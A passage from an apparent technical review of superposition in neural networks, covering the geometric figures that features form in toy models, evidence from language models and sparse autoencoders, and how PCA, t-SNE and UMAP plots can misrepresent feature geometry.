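In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every sparsity level, even where ordinary training kept all 100. This shows that attacks can make dropping features worthwhile, but the set-up made the outcome almost inevitable. When features are active 10% of the time, an attack has a size of about 1, five times the largest value of a weak feature.

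The result also shows why the total of −1 is ambiguous. The 30 remaining features occupy 20 dimensions. Ten perpendicular triangles would fill these exactly and give every feature a total of −1. Ten opposite pairs and ten features with one dimension each would also fill them, but the average total would be −0.67. The individual dot products would distinguish the two arrangements. Elimadi does not explain why the remaining features keep their geometry.

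### Which properties recur?

The table compares the designs for equally important features and two hidden numbers.

| Design | Is negative interference harmful when one feature is active? | What fits in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error with a ReLU output | No | Opposite pairs, then polygons with about five to seven arrows |
| Target-only loss without a ReLU | No, but it adds noise when others are active | Any number of arrows, evenly spaced or in bundles |
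| Classifier | No, it helps separate the classes | Any number of classes, evenly spaced if lengths are fixed |
| Squared hidden numbers | No, but either sign causes errors when two are active | Any number of arrows, often in no regular figure |
| ReLU on the hidden layer as well | No | Two features without error, then increasing overlap |

In all these designs, features can share dimensions when the loss from their overlap is smaller than the loss from leaving some out. Regular polygons are less general. They occur in both classifiers and the ReLU output model, but the limit on their number of corners comes from squared error on every output, together with variation in how strongly features are active. The preference for opposite pairs comes from the output ReLU.

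Perpendicular blocks also occur under cross-entropy, a very different loss. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, studied classifiers whose class vectors and hidden states all have length 1. For six classes in four dimensions, two of the best-separated arrangements are a tetrahedron with a perpendicular opposite pair, and two triangles in perpendicular planes. The loss includes a temperature, a constant that sets how strongly the softmax favours the highest score. The first arrangement has the lower cross-entropy at very low temperatures and the second at very high ones, so changing this constant can change the shape even when the numbers of classes and dimensions stay the same.

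## Do the shapes persist in more than two dimensions?

The shapes persist in larger toy models. A network with 30 hidden dimensions divides them into small subspaces at right angles to each other and arranges the features in each as a pair, a triangle or a pentagon, rather than arranging all its features in a single polytope. Language models store far more features per dimension than these small figures can hold, and there is little evidence that they contain such figures.

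### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU output models with n = 400 equally important features and m = 30, at many levels of sparsity. Nobody can draw arrows in 30 dimensions, so they plotted summary numbers. The first was the number of hidden dimensions per represented feature:

D* = m / Σ_i ‖W_i‖²

The sum roughly counts the represented features, because each has a squared length close to 1. As features became rarer and more of them fit, D* stuck at two values, 1 and 1/2, rather than falling smoothly. At 1/2 the features had formed opposite pairs, each sharing one dimension, and this arrangement lasted over a wide range of sparsity. The size of the network hardly mattered as long as n was much larger than m. Doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of features learned.

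A geometric limit helps explain why 1/2 is so persistent. In m dimensions, at most 2m arrows can all be at least 90° apart, and m perpendicular opposite pairs reach this limit, forming a square in the plane. Any additional arrow must interfere positively with another, which causes errors even when only one feature is active. Based on the losses worked out earlier, pairs become better than single features below p = 0.57, while pentagons become better than squares only at about p = 0.2, so pairs are the best of these arrangements over a wide range of p.

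Elhage and colleagues then plotted D_i, the share of a dimension that each feature receives. The values clustered at a few fractions, each matching a known geometric shape. Each fraction equals d/k, where k is the number of equal-length arrows spread evenly through the shape's d dimensions.

| Figure | Dimensions | Features | D_i | Error removed per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
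| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1.50 |
| Opposite pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 2.02 |
| Square antiprism | 3 | 8 | 3/8 | 1.97 |

Some features had a D_i of 0 because the network had not learned them. The last column is calculated for the one-active limit with unit arrows and no biases, where the loss from dropping one feature counts as 1. On this measure, the pair, the pentagon and the antiprism (two facing squares, one twisted relative to the other) are nearly tied. The antiprism holds eight features in three dimensions, but leaks between neighbours cancel its advantage over three pairs. Longer arrows and negative biases would favour the more crowded figures, as they did in two dimensions.

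The triangle and the tetrahedron are harder to explain, since they remove much less error per dimension. Both are simplexes, which fit k features into k − 1 dimensions and so lose only one direction of the input. Elhage and colleagues argue that the best direction to lose is the one in which all k features are equally active, because sparse inputs rarely have that pattern. But with unit arrows and no biases, a triangle is never the best use of two dimensions. One feature per dimension is better above p = 4/7, and two per dimension are better below it. The triangles may therefore depend on adjusted lengths and biases, or come from training runs that stopped short of the best arrangement, as often happens in the plane.

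### A triangle and a pair in three dimensions

Five features in three dimensions show how a larger solution splits up. Give the features these arrows:

- W_1 = (0.5, 0.87, 0)
- W_2 = (0.5, −0.87, 0)
- W_3 = (−1, 0, 0)
- W_4 = (0, 0, 1)
- W_5 = (0, 0, −1)

The first three form an equilateral triangle in the horizontal plane, and the last two form an opposite pair on the vertical axis. Joining all five tips gives a triangular bipyramid, which is two pyramids that share a triangular base. Mathematicians call this way of combining figures in perpendicular subspaces a tegum product.

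The dot product between a feature of the triangle and a feature of the pair is 0, so each feature keeps the share of a dimension it would have in its own figure, 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair. The total is 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, so the five features use all three dimensions. An equal split would give each feature 3/5. Elhage and colleagues expected a cluster at 3/5 but instead found points at 2/3 and 1/2 together, which is good evidence that the features formed the bipyramid, or at least its two parts.

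The bipyramid is also the solution to the Thomson problem for five repelling charges. In the toy network, however, two opposite pairs plus a feature with its own dimension have a slightly lower loss than the bipyramid when features are rare but sometimes active together (0.67p² against about 0.71p²). Similarly, an opposite pair plus a separate feature has a slightly lower loss than a triangle.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks favour perpendicular parts because having many features interfere at once could greatly increase the loss. For example, a network with 30 perpendicular pairs represents 60 features, and at p = 0.05 an average of three are active per input, so the one-active limit describes the whole network badly. But each feature can collide only with its own partner, and 93% of inputs contain no collision. The two features on each line therefore behave almost as if only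 one were ever active at a time, so the analysis of one- and two-dimensional networks still applies to the parts of a larger one.

The shapes are not always clean. In a later comment published with the original paper, Henighan and Olah, two of its authors, reported that clean shapes often depended on "pressure", their term for the number of features competing for room. Structure seemed cleaner with more competing features, especially when features were very sparse, and with longer training. They described this as a brief investigation and gave no measurements. The effect of pressure makes sense because a network with spare room loses little if its arrows are slightly uneven.

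### What a plane cannot show

Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and five unit arrows in a plane can't be arranged so that every pair has a lower one. In a space with many dimensions, even randomly chosen directions usually have dot products much closer to zero.

Random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. In m dimensions, a random unit vector's squared dot products with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/m and a typical dot product is about 1/√m. That is 0.71 in the plane, 0.18 in 30 dimensions and 0.03 in 1,000. Neighboring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, but a hundred billion random directions in 1,000 dimensions would probably include no two that close.

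Interference in such a space comes from many small leaks instead of a few large ones. Suppose ten random features are active in 1,000 dimensions, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their leaks into an inactive feature's output are a mix of positive and negative values, which typically add up to about 0.06 in size. Nearly 300 features would have to be active for the total to typically reach 0.31, the amount that one fully active feature leaks into its neighbour in a pentagon. A slightly negative bias therefore removes most of the interference.

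Guo and colleagues describe these as two regimes. With few dimensions and few active features, the geometry of individual arrows determines the loss, and the arrows form pairs and polytopes. With many of both, the loss depends on the statistics of the overlaps. Their theory replaces the leaks with random noise from a bell curve, whose variance is proportional to the average squared overlap:

(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

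Here r is the number of represented features. The average can't be lower than this for r arrows of equal length, and it approaches 1/m when r is much larger than m. The theory contains no shapes, yet it accurately predicts the loss of trained networks with 10,000 features. When every feature is represented, the predicted loss is slightly too high. Guo and colleagues attribute the error to the finite size of the networks, and acknowledge that the bell curve doesn't capture the fine structure of the arrows.

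Some order can remain even in this regime. The same expression also sets a minimum for the largest overlap between any two arrows, since the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average. Arrows that reach this minimum all have the same overlap, apart from its sign, and form a set called an equiangular tight frame. In m dimensions, such a frame can have at most m(m + 1)/2 arrows. That limit is three in the plane, so the triangle is the only such frame there with more arrows than dimensions (ignoring reversed arrows). In 1,000 dimensions the limit is 500,500, though a frame of a given size may not exist.

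Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note that the weights of toy models resemble these frames in certain cases. They also prove that if each feature is either on or off and the network only has to identify the active ones, an equiangular tight frame with a suitable bias can do so for any set of up to roughly √m active features. If the active set is random and the arrows are spread well enough, the limit rises to the order of m/log n. In the plane these limits are tiny, and a pentagon fails when just two features 144° apart are active.

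In a triangle, every overlap is negative, so it is harmless when only one feature is active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show that in an equiangular tight frame with more than m + 1 arrows, at most one arrow can have overlaps that are mostly of one sign. The interference in a large network of this kind can't be mostly negative, as it is in pairs and triangles, and the overlaps have to be small instead.

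### Describing a shape without a plot

Ivanov and colleagues propose a way to find shapes in networks with too many dimensions to plot. They first distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. In incidental interference, features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might share a direction because they rarely occur in the same text, so the overlap saves room and does little harm. In structural interference, features such as the days of the week might share a subspace because the model needs to represent how they relate to one another. A researcher would like to undo incidental interference, but undoing structural interference would destroy information.

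The main tool is the frame operator, F = WWᵀ, an m × m matrix. F is a sum of one term per feature, so unlike the overlap matrix, it doesn't depend on the order in which the features are listed.

F measures how crowded each direction of the hidden layer is. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the sum of the squared dot products between v and all the feature arrows. In the example of the triangle and the pair,

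F = diag(3/2, 3/2, 2)

The entry 2 is for the vertical axis, where each of the pair's two arrows contributes 1. The triangle contributes 3/2 in every horizontal direction. The numbers 3/2 and 2 are the eigenvalues of F, and their eigenspaces are the horizontal plane and the vertical line. Rotating the hidden layer rotates the eigenspaces but doesn't change the eigenvalues. Dividing a feature's squared length by the eigenvalue of its eigenspace gives its share of a dimension, which is 1/(3/2) = 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each feature in the pair.

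For each feature, Ivanov and colleagues then calculate how much of its squared length lies in each eigenspace. They call this the feature's spectral measure. A feature that lies entirely in one eigenspace interferes only with other features that have a component there.

They prove that this separation is unavoidable when a network uses its dimensions fully, meaning that the values of D_i add up to m. The proof compares D_i with the leverage score, the largest share of the total squared overlap that feature i has along any direction. (Olah used the same quantity to look for memorised digits.) D_i never exceeds the leverage score, and the leverage scores add up to m if the arrows span the hidden layer. If the D_i also add up to m, each must equal its leverage score, which happens only if the feature lies in a single eigenspace. The features then fall into perpendicular groups, and within each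 group the total squared overlap is the same along every direction the group spans.

This explains why the toy model has perpendicular parts but not why they are small. Thirty pairs perpendicular to one another all have the eigenvalue 2, so all 60 features lie in one 30-dimensional eigenspace of the frame operator. Any other even arrangement of 60 unit arrows would give the same result. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread identifies the exact figure only for simplexes. For other figures, they use the pattern of dot products within each group.

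Their 3,200 test networks had 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and activity probabilities from 1 down to 0.01. All of them came close to using their dimensions fully, but when features were very sparse, some features spread across several eigenspaces. One possible reason, based on Henighan and Olah's comment about pressure, is that the largest networks had only two features per dimension and could have stored many more at p = 0.01.

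The spectral method can't distinguish which kind of interference produced a figure. Ivanov and colleagues made up an example of structural interference in which rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails have exactly the same arrows as the five features above, even though those five could be independent. A researcher still has to look at the data to tell the two cases apart, as with the ring of months.

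### Evidence from language models

From the start, Elhage and colleagues called the geometry "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. They expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure that the geometry would. But Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that equiangular tight frames have appeared in the last layer of some non-language models trained for a very long time.

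The easiest arrows to measure in a language model are those of its output layer, which has one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured these vectors in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a vector of appreciable length, although there were far more tokens than the m hidden dimensions, so by this measure the models were in superposition. After rescaling the vectors to length 1, Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They did not fit a line because the data were too noisy.

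Liu and colleagues connect this to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error falls as the model grows. If the error comes from interference, and interference depends on squared overlaps, the error should fall as 1/m. In a toy model, they added a rule that pushed all arrows towards length 1, so that nearly every feature was represented. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequency. In the language models, after allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. This agreement is suggestive, but wider models usually also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers contribute to the loss in a way their theory doesn't describe.

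The overlap measurements are weak evidence about shape, because the average squared overlap is proportional to 1/m for both random vectors and regular figures. It is 1/m for random vectors, and it would be 0.6/m for a network made entirely of pentagons in perpendicular planes, where each feature overlaps with only four others. The 1/m trend therefore shows only that the vectors are spread fairly evenly. The full distribution of overlaps would distinguish the two cases, since random vectors give a bell curve, while the pentagons would give a large spike at zero and two small ones at 0.31 and −0.81.

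In their toy model, Liu and colleagues measured how much the overlaps varied as well as their average. Among the features with arrows longer than 1, the sizes of the overlaps usually varied much less than they would among random vectors, especially when the features were about equally common. The arrows had therefore moved towards an equiangular tight frame, in which all the overlaps are the same size. Such an arrangement is regular, but it doesn't divide into small separate figures.

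Counting gives a stronger argument against small figures in the output layer. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens and 1,000 hidden numbers. The values of D_i can't add up to more than 1,000, so their average is at most 0.02. The most crowded figure that Elhage and colleagues identified, the square antiprism, gives each feature 0.375. At most 2,666 tokens, about 5%, could have a share that large. A few tokens might still form pairs or pentagons, but most can't. The argument simplifies by counting only tokens as features, but a model that also represents many other concepts would have even less room per feature.

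Opposite pairs occur among the directions that sparse autoencoders find in a model's hidden states. Sun and colleagues measured them with a score that is close to 1 when two dictionary entries are exact opposites, in both the directions that activate them and the directions they write. Two nearly identical entries would also score highly, but the researchers checked and found none. If each entry's two directions are the same, entries forming a triangle would score 0.25 and entries forming a pentagon 0.65. Most entries active on more than 30% of text fragments scored above 0.9. The pattern held in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, at different layers and for two types of autoencoder.

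To check whether these directions were an artifact of the autoencoder, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the frequently active entries from Gemma's hidden states and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no frequently active entries. When they removed an equal number of rarer entries instead, frequently active ones still appeared. The model therefore contains these directions, and at least some have a function. One pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing it changed that uncertainty.

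The experiment doesn't show that the model stores two features on each line. The two arrows could be halves of one variable, as Dorrell proposes, with the line coming from the model and the method splitting it in two.

The rare entries were less likely to have an opposite, and they matter more for the toy model because its pairs store rare features. Autoencoders are unlikely to miss such pairs. Dorrell cites a proof by Cui and co-workers that autoencoders can recover extremely sparse features whose arrows are all at least 90° apart, and opposite pairs meet this condition when the pairs are perpendicular to each other. If language models commonly stored rare features in such pairs, autoencoders should have found many of them.

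## What goes wrong when many dimensions are flattened to two?

The directions that autoencoders find in a language model have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a two-dimensional plot has to leave most of them out. Plots of toy models with two hidden dimensions leave nothing out, but a flattened plot of a larger layer can look the same and still show the wrong overlaps between features.

### Perpendicular vectors that form a pentagon

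The three edges that meet at a corner of a cube are perpendicular, but when viewed along the cube's long diagonal through that corner, they appear as three arrows 120° apart, each 0.82 times its true length. This is the triangle from the toy model, and the textbook *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (2011) calls it the Mercedes-Benz frame.

A pentagon arises in the same way from five dimensions. Let e_1 to e_5 be unit vectors along the five axes, and project them onto the plane spanned by

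u = √(2/5) (cos 0°, cos 72°, cos 144°, cos 216°, cos 288°)

v = √(2/5) (sin 0°, sin 72°, sin 144°, sin 216°, sin 288°)

The squared cosines and the squared sines each add up to 5/2, so the factor √(2/5) gives u and v length 1. They are also perpendicular. The coordinates of e_k in the plane are its dot products with u and v, which are the k-th entries of the two lists. The five vectors therefore appear as arrows of length √(2/5) ≈ 0.63 that end at the corners of a regular pentagon.

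In the plot, neighbouring arrows have a dot product of 0.12 and the other pairs have −0.32. The three dimensions left out of the plot contribute −0.12 and 0.32 respectively, so every dot product in the full space is zero and features stored along these vectors would not interfere.

Other planes give other figures from the same five vectors.

| Plane spanned by | What the plot shows | Squared length kept |
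|---|---|---|
| u and v | Regular pentagon, arrows of length 0.63 | 40% of every vector |
| e_1 − e_2 and e_3 − e_4 | Square, arrows of length 0.71, fifth vector at the origin | 50% of four vectors, none of the fifth |
| e_1 and e_2 | Two perpendicular arrows of length 1, the rest at the origin | All of two vectors, none of the other three |

Elhage and colleagues' network learned these same three figures as its features became sparser. Here, though, all three are views of a single set of vectors without superposition.

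The resemblance arises because W maps the toy network's five perpendicular input axes into a plane, so a toy pentagon is also a flattened image of five perpendicular vectors, apart from its scale. But the toy network's hidden layer has only those two dimensions, and the output has to be computed from them, whereas a larger model still has the dimensions that a plot of it leaves out.

Mathematicians have known the general result since 1940, when Hugo Hadwiger proved that the arrows to the corners of any regular polygon or polytope are a projection of perpendicular vectors of equal length (recounted in López-Sauceda and Aragón, *Eutacticity in sea urchin evolution*, 2007). He also showed that if the arrows are the columns of a matrix A, they are such a projection exactly when AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. *Topics on mathematical crystallography* (2014) treats the case AAᵀ = I, where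 the original vectors have length 1, as an instance of Naimark's theorem from quantum measurement.

Irregular figures can also pass the test, such as an equilateral triangle combined with two perpendicular arrows. If the original space has more dimensions than there are vectors, no test is needed, because any figure is a projection of perpendicular unit vectors once it is drawn small enough. The extra dimensions leave room for coordinates that cancel the overlaps in the drawing. Therefore only the lengths of the arrows in a flattened figure, not its shape, limit what the true angles can be.

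### What principal components keep

Most flattened plots use the plane of the first two principal components. This projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two points that coincide in the plot may be far apart in the full space. It can make angles either larger or smaller.

Principal component analysis also subtracts the average vector before finding directions, which changes the angles between the vectors. Any two vectors become exact opposites once their average is subtracted, even if they were only 10° apart. Five perpendicular vectors of equal length end up 104° apart. An opposite pair in a principal component plot may therefore result from subtracting the average alone.

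Perpendicular vectors of equal length cause a further problem, because no direction has more variance than any other. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) criticise the flattened plots that biologists use to compare cells. They note that principal component analysis of equidistant points amounts to a random projection, which can show many structures or outliers that aren't real.

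In this situation a very slight pattern is enough to determine the plane. For example, twelve unit vectors can be arranged in a cycle so that each has a dot product of 0.05 with its two neighbours and zero with the rest. Neighbours are then 87° apart, so the vectors barely interfere. Yet the first two components show a perfect circle in the right order, with neighbours 30° apart. The plane keeps 20% of the variance, compared with 18% for twelve perpendicular vectors. Such a plot understates the angle between neighbours by almost 60°, but their order is real, and co-occurrence in the data could explain it, as it does for the months.

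### Curves from random walks

Researchers also use principal components to plot paths, such as the movement of a network's weights during training. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) asked what such a plot looks like if every step is random.

In a space with many dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to each other. The squared distance between two points on the path is then nearly proportional to the number of steps between them, so all long walks have almost the same shape. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that after t of T steps, the walk's position along component k is proportional to

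(1/k) cos(πkt/T)

In a long random walk through many dimensions, the kth principal component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. The walk's position follows cos θ along the first component, running steadily from one end to the other, and cos 2θ along the second, going out and coming back. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots matched these curves closely.

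A random walk flattened to two dimensions produces a smooth arc that accounts for three quarters of the variance every time, so such an arc isn't strong evidence of an orderly process. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also compared random walks with the training of two image classifiers, a linear model and a deep network, and found that the variance in training was distributed much as in a random walk with drift. Training isn't random, since it reduces the loss, but neither the arc nor its high share of the variance shows this.

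In the essay *the purposeful drunkard*, an interpretability researcher describes misreading a two-dimensional plot. The researcher was randomly sampling the weights of a small network, and every large-scale measurement suggested that the sampler was unbiased. But a plot of the first two components showed a neat curve, so the researcher and a colleague concluded that the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction. Later the researcher plotted pure random walks, which looked random in five dimensions but formed similar curves in 100 or more. A reply to the essay warns against dismissing every such curve, because when a system develops in stages, a turning point in the curve can line up with a real stage.

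Data that vary smoothly can produce similar curves without any randomness. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Shinn on signals that are smooth or shifted in time, in which the components oscillate although the signals do not. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple case. Every neuron i responds with the same bump z(t), scaled by a_i, but with a small time shift τ_i:

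a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z'(t)

The first component resembles the bump and the second resembles its slope, which is positive and then negative. The analysis finds at least two components even though the neurons share one signal. Feature directions for ordered things, such as years or sizes, can form an arc for much the same reason if their overlaps shrink gradually with distance in the order, so the bend in the arc need not represent a second property.

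### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots have no angles

t-SNE and UMAP do not project onto a plane. They place each point on the page so that its close neighbours stay close, and they allow larger distances to change. t-SNE starts by turning the true distances d_ij into neighbour probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij²/2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−d_ik²/2σ_i²)

It chooses the width σ_i separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then moves the points around the page until their neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible.

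The resulting map has no meaningful origin, so readers cannot use it to measure the angles between features. Cluster sizes are also unreliable. The width σ_i is large where points are sparse and small where they are dense, so a loose cluster and a tight one can appear the same size.

Distances in a t-SNE map are also unreliable, because adding a constant C to every squared distance in the original data leaves the map unchanged. The addition multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. Multiplying all the original distances by a constant doesn't change the map either, because σ_i adjusts. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace many of the method's failures to this cancellation.

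t-SNE can produce exactly the same map for feature directions that interfere heavily and for directions that hardly interfere at all. The squared distance between two unit vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2cos θ. Shrinking every cosine by the same factor is equivalent to rescaling the distances and adding a constant to their squares, so the t-SNE map stays the same. Suppose that features have a cosine of 0.8 within a cluster and 0.1 between clusters, or angles of 37° and 84°. Dividing both cosines by ten gives angles of 85° and 89°, which removes most of the interference but need not change the map.

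t-SNE is also least stable when vectors are nearly perpendicular. Unit feature vectors with small overlaps are almost equally far apart, since all their squared distances are close to 2. Bergam and colleagues proved that every map t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can also come from points that are almost equidistant. In one demonstration, they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% at most and got strikingly different maps depending on the changes. UMAP was extremely unstable on the same data.

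A single extra point can do as much damage. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. Then they added one point at the average of all the others. In so many dimensions, this added point was the nearest neighbour of most points, and the two clusters disappeared from the map.

t-SNE also hides points that really are far from the rest. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, it mixed the frauds in with the others, while principal components kept most of them apart. An unusual feature direction could disappear into a cluster in the same way.

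Chari and Pachter measured the distortion in real data, mostly from mouse cells. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening. The average dissimilarity was above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no neighbours in common, so a typical cell kept fewer than half of its neighbours. Within small groups of cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew 4-fold to 200-fold. Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant, and that arrangement preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

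Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that distances are the wrong thing to measure. When they predicted a cell's type from its neighbours in the plot, they were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time with the elephant-shaped plot or a plot of two principal components. Most of the type labels came from clustering the same data, which could have biased the comparison, but a simulation with known types gave the same result. But every method preserved fewer than 40% of a cell's exact nearest neighbours.

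The two sides agree that these maps distort distances. They disagree about whether the maps are useful for exploring data, and Lause and colleagues have the better evidence on that point. If a UMAP plot places the directions for sports words together, those directions are probably related. Prieto and colleagues used UMAP this way, colouring their word directions by categories of meaning. But a reader cannot judge how much the features interfere from the gap between two clusters or the width of one.

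### When the arrows are estimates

In a language model the arrows usually come from a sparse autoencoder, and they can be wrong before anyone flattens them.

One toy experiment tested this on a ReLU output model with two hidden numbers and four features, x_1, x_2, y_1 and y_2. Every input had one active x and one active y. The network learned a square, with x_1 opposite x_2 and y_1 opposite y_2. The experimenters then trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states and compared the directions the autoencoders found with the known arrows.

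Most of the directions lay halfway between an x and a y, 45° from each, so they represented combinations such as "x_2 and y_1" instead of single features. When the active x and y always had the same strength, only one of five autoencoders found any true features. When the strengths were independent, the autoencoders learned the combinations even more cleanly.

The cause is these autoencoders' sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the total activity of the dictionary entries. If x and y are both active with strength a, two entries along the true directions have a total activity of 2a, while one entry along the diagonal needs only 1.41a. The table gives the average total activity, assuming unit arrows, strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and perfect reconstruction.

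| Inputs | True directions | Diagonal directions |
|---|---|---|
| One x and one y, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| One x and one y, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Only one active feature in three quarters of inputs | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The experimenters also tried the data in the last row, and the autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not reliably. By this calculation, the true directions have the lower penalty for this data, so the remaining failures probably come from training that stopped at a worse solution, as it often does in two dimensions. The experimenters tried penalizing similar dictionary directions as well, but this did not help. It could not have distinguished the two answers, because four diagonal arrows have the same angles between them as the four true ones.

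Readers of the experiment objected that the autoencoders had not made a mistake, since nothing in the hidden states showed that the experimenters' four directions were the true ones. This is right for the data with equal strengths, where all the hidden states lie on the two diagonals. The experimenters accepted that the combinations are the more natural features there.

The objection is weaker when the strengths are independent. The hidden states then fill a square evenly, and their variance is the same in every direction, so principal component analysis can't single out any axes. But positions along the x and y axes are independent of each other, unlike positions along the two diagonals, so a method that finds independent directions, such as independent component analysis, could recover the original axes. The sparsity penalty favours the diagonals even though the data contain this information.

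A plot of the learned directions would not reveal the problem. Four diagonal arrows form a square, and because the plot's orientation is arbitrary, it looks the same as the square of true features. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check which inputs activate each direction.

### Checking a flattened plot

The first check is to report how much of each vector's squared length the plane keeps. For unit vectors i and j with shares s_i and s_j, the true dot product can differ from the one on the page by at most

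√((1 − s_i)(1 − s_j))

In the pentagon of perpendicular vectors, the plane keeps 0.4 of each vector's squared length. Neighbours have a dot product of 0.12 on the page, so their true dot product could be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.72, which corresponds to angles from 118° to 44°. If the plane kept 95% of each vector's squared length, the true angle between neighbours drawn 72° apart would be between 70° and 76°. These shares should be calculated from the original vectors, before any centring. t-SNE and UMAP do not project onto a plane, so the nearest equivalent is the fraction of each point's neighbours that stay neighbours on the page. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package that lets users see such distortions.

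The next check is to compare the plot with the full overlap matrix, calculated from all the coordinates. For five perpendicular unit vectors, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which rules out the pentagon seen in toy models. Prieto and colleagues printed these matrices for their twelve artificial features, so readers did not have to rely on a projection. With thousands of features the matrix is too large to read, but a histogram of its entries still shows whether the overlaps are large.

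Projecting the vectors onto other planes can show whether a polygon is actually flat. A pentagon that lies in a plane has no extent perpendicular to that plane, and from an oblique angle it looks like a squashed pentagon. Mutually perpendicular vectors that look like a pentagon in one projection can look like a square or a pair of arrows in another. For t-SNE and UMAP, the corresponding test is to change the settings and the random seed. Chari and Pachter compared maps made with 5 and 50 neighbours, and some groups of cells seemed to exist in only one of two experimental conditions until the setting changed.

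The fourth check is to run the same procedure on data without the suspected structure. If the researcher searched many planes for the best picture, they have to repeat that search on the random data, because some plane will usually show an attractive pattern by chance. A comment on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests shuffling the data to break their correlations, recalculating the principal components many times, and comparing their variances with the originals.

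That test works for a set of separate features, but it can mislead for a path. Shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the continuity between successive points, so even a random walk would look far more structured than its shuffled version. The right comparison for a path is a random walk with the same number and size of steps. One way to make one is to flip the sign of each step in the path at random and add the steps up again.

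The last check, which usually takes the most work, is to intervene on the model. A researcher can add one feature's vector to the hidden state and measure how the outputs change. In a toy pentagon, all four of the other features' outputs change before the ReLU, whereas with perpendicular vectors only that feature's own output changes. A researcher can also remove the hidden state's component in the plotted plane. This removes a true two-dimensional pentagon entirely but leaves 60% of the squared length of each perpendicular vector, so the model may still be able to read all five features.

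Interventions also need a control, since any large enough push can change a model's output. The usual control is a push of the same size in a direction outside the plane, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment on the ring of weekdays.
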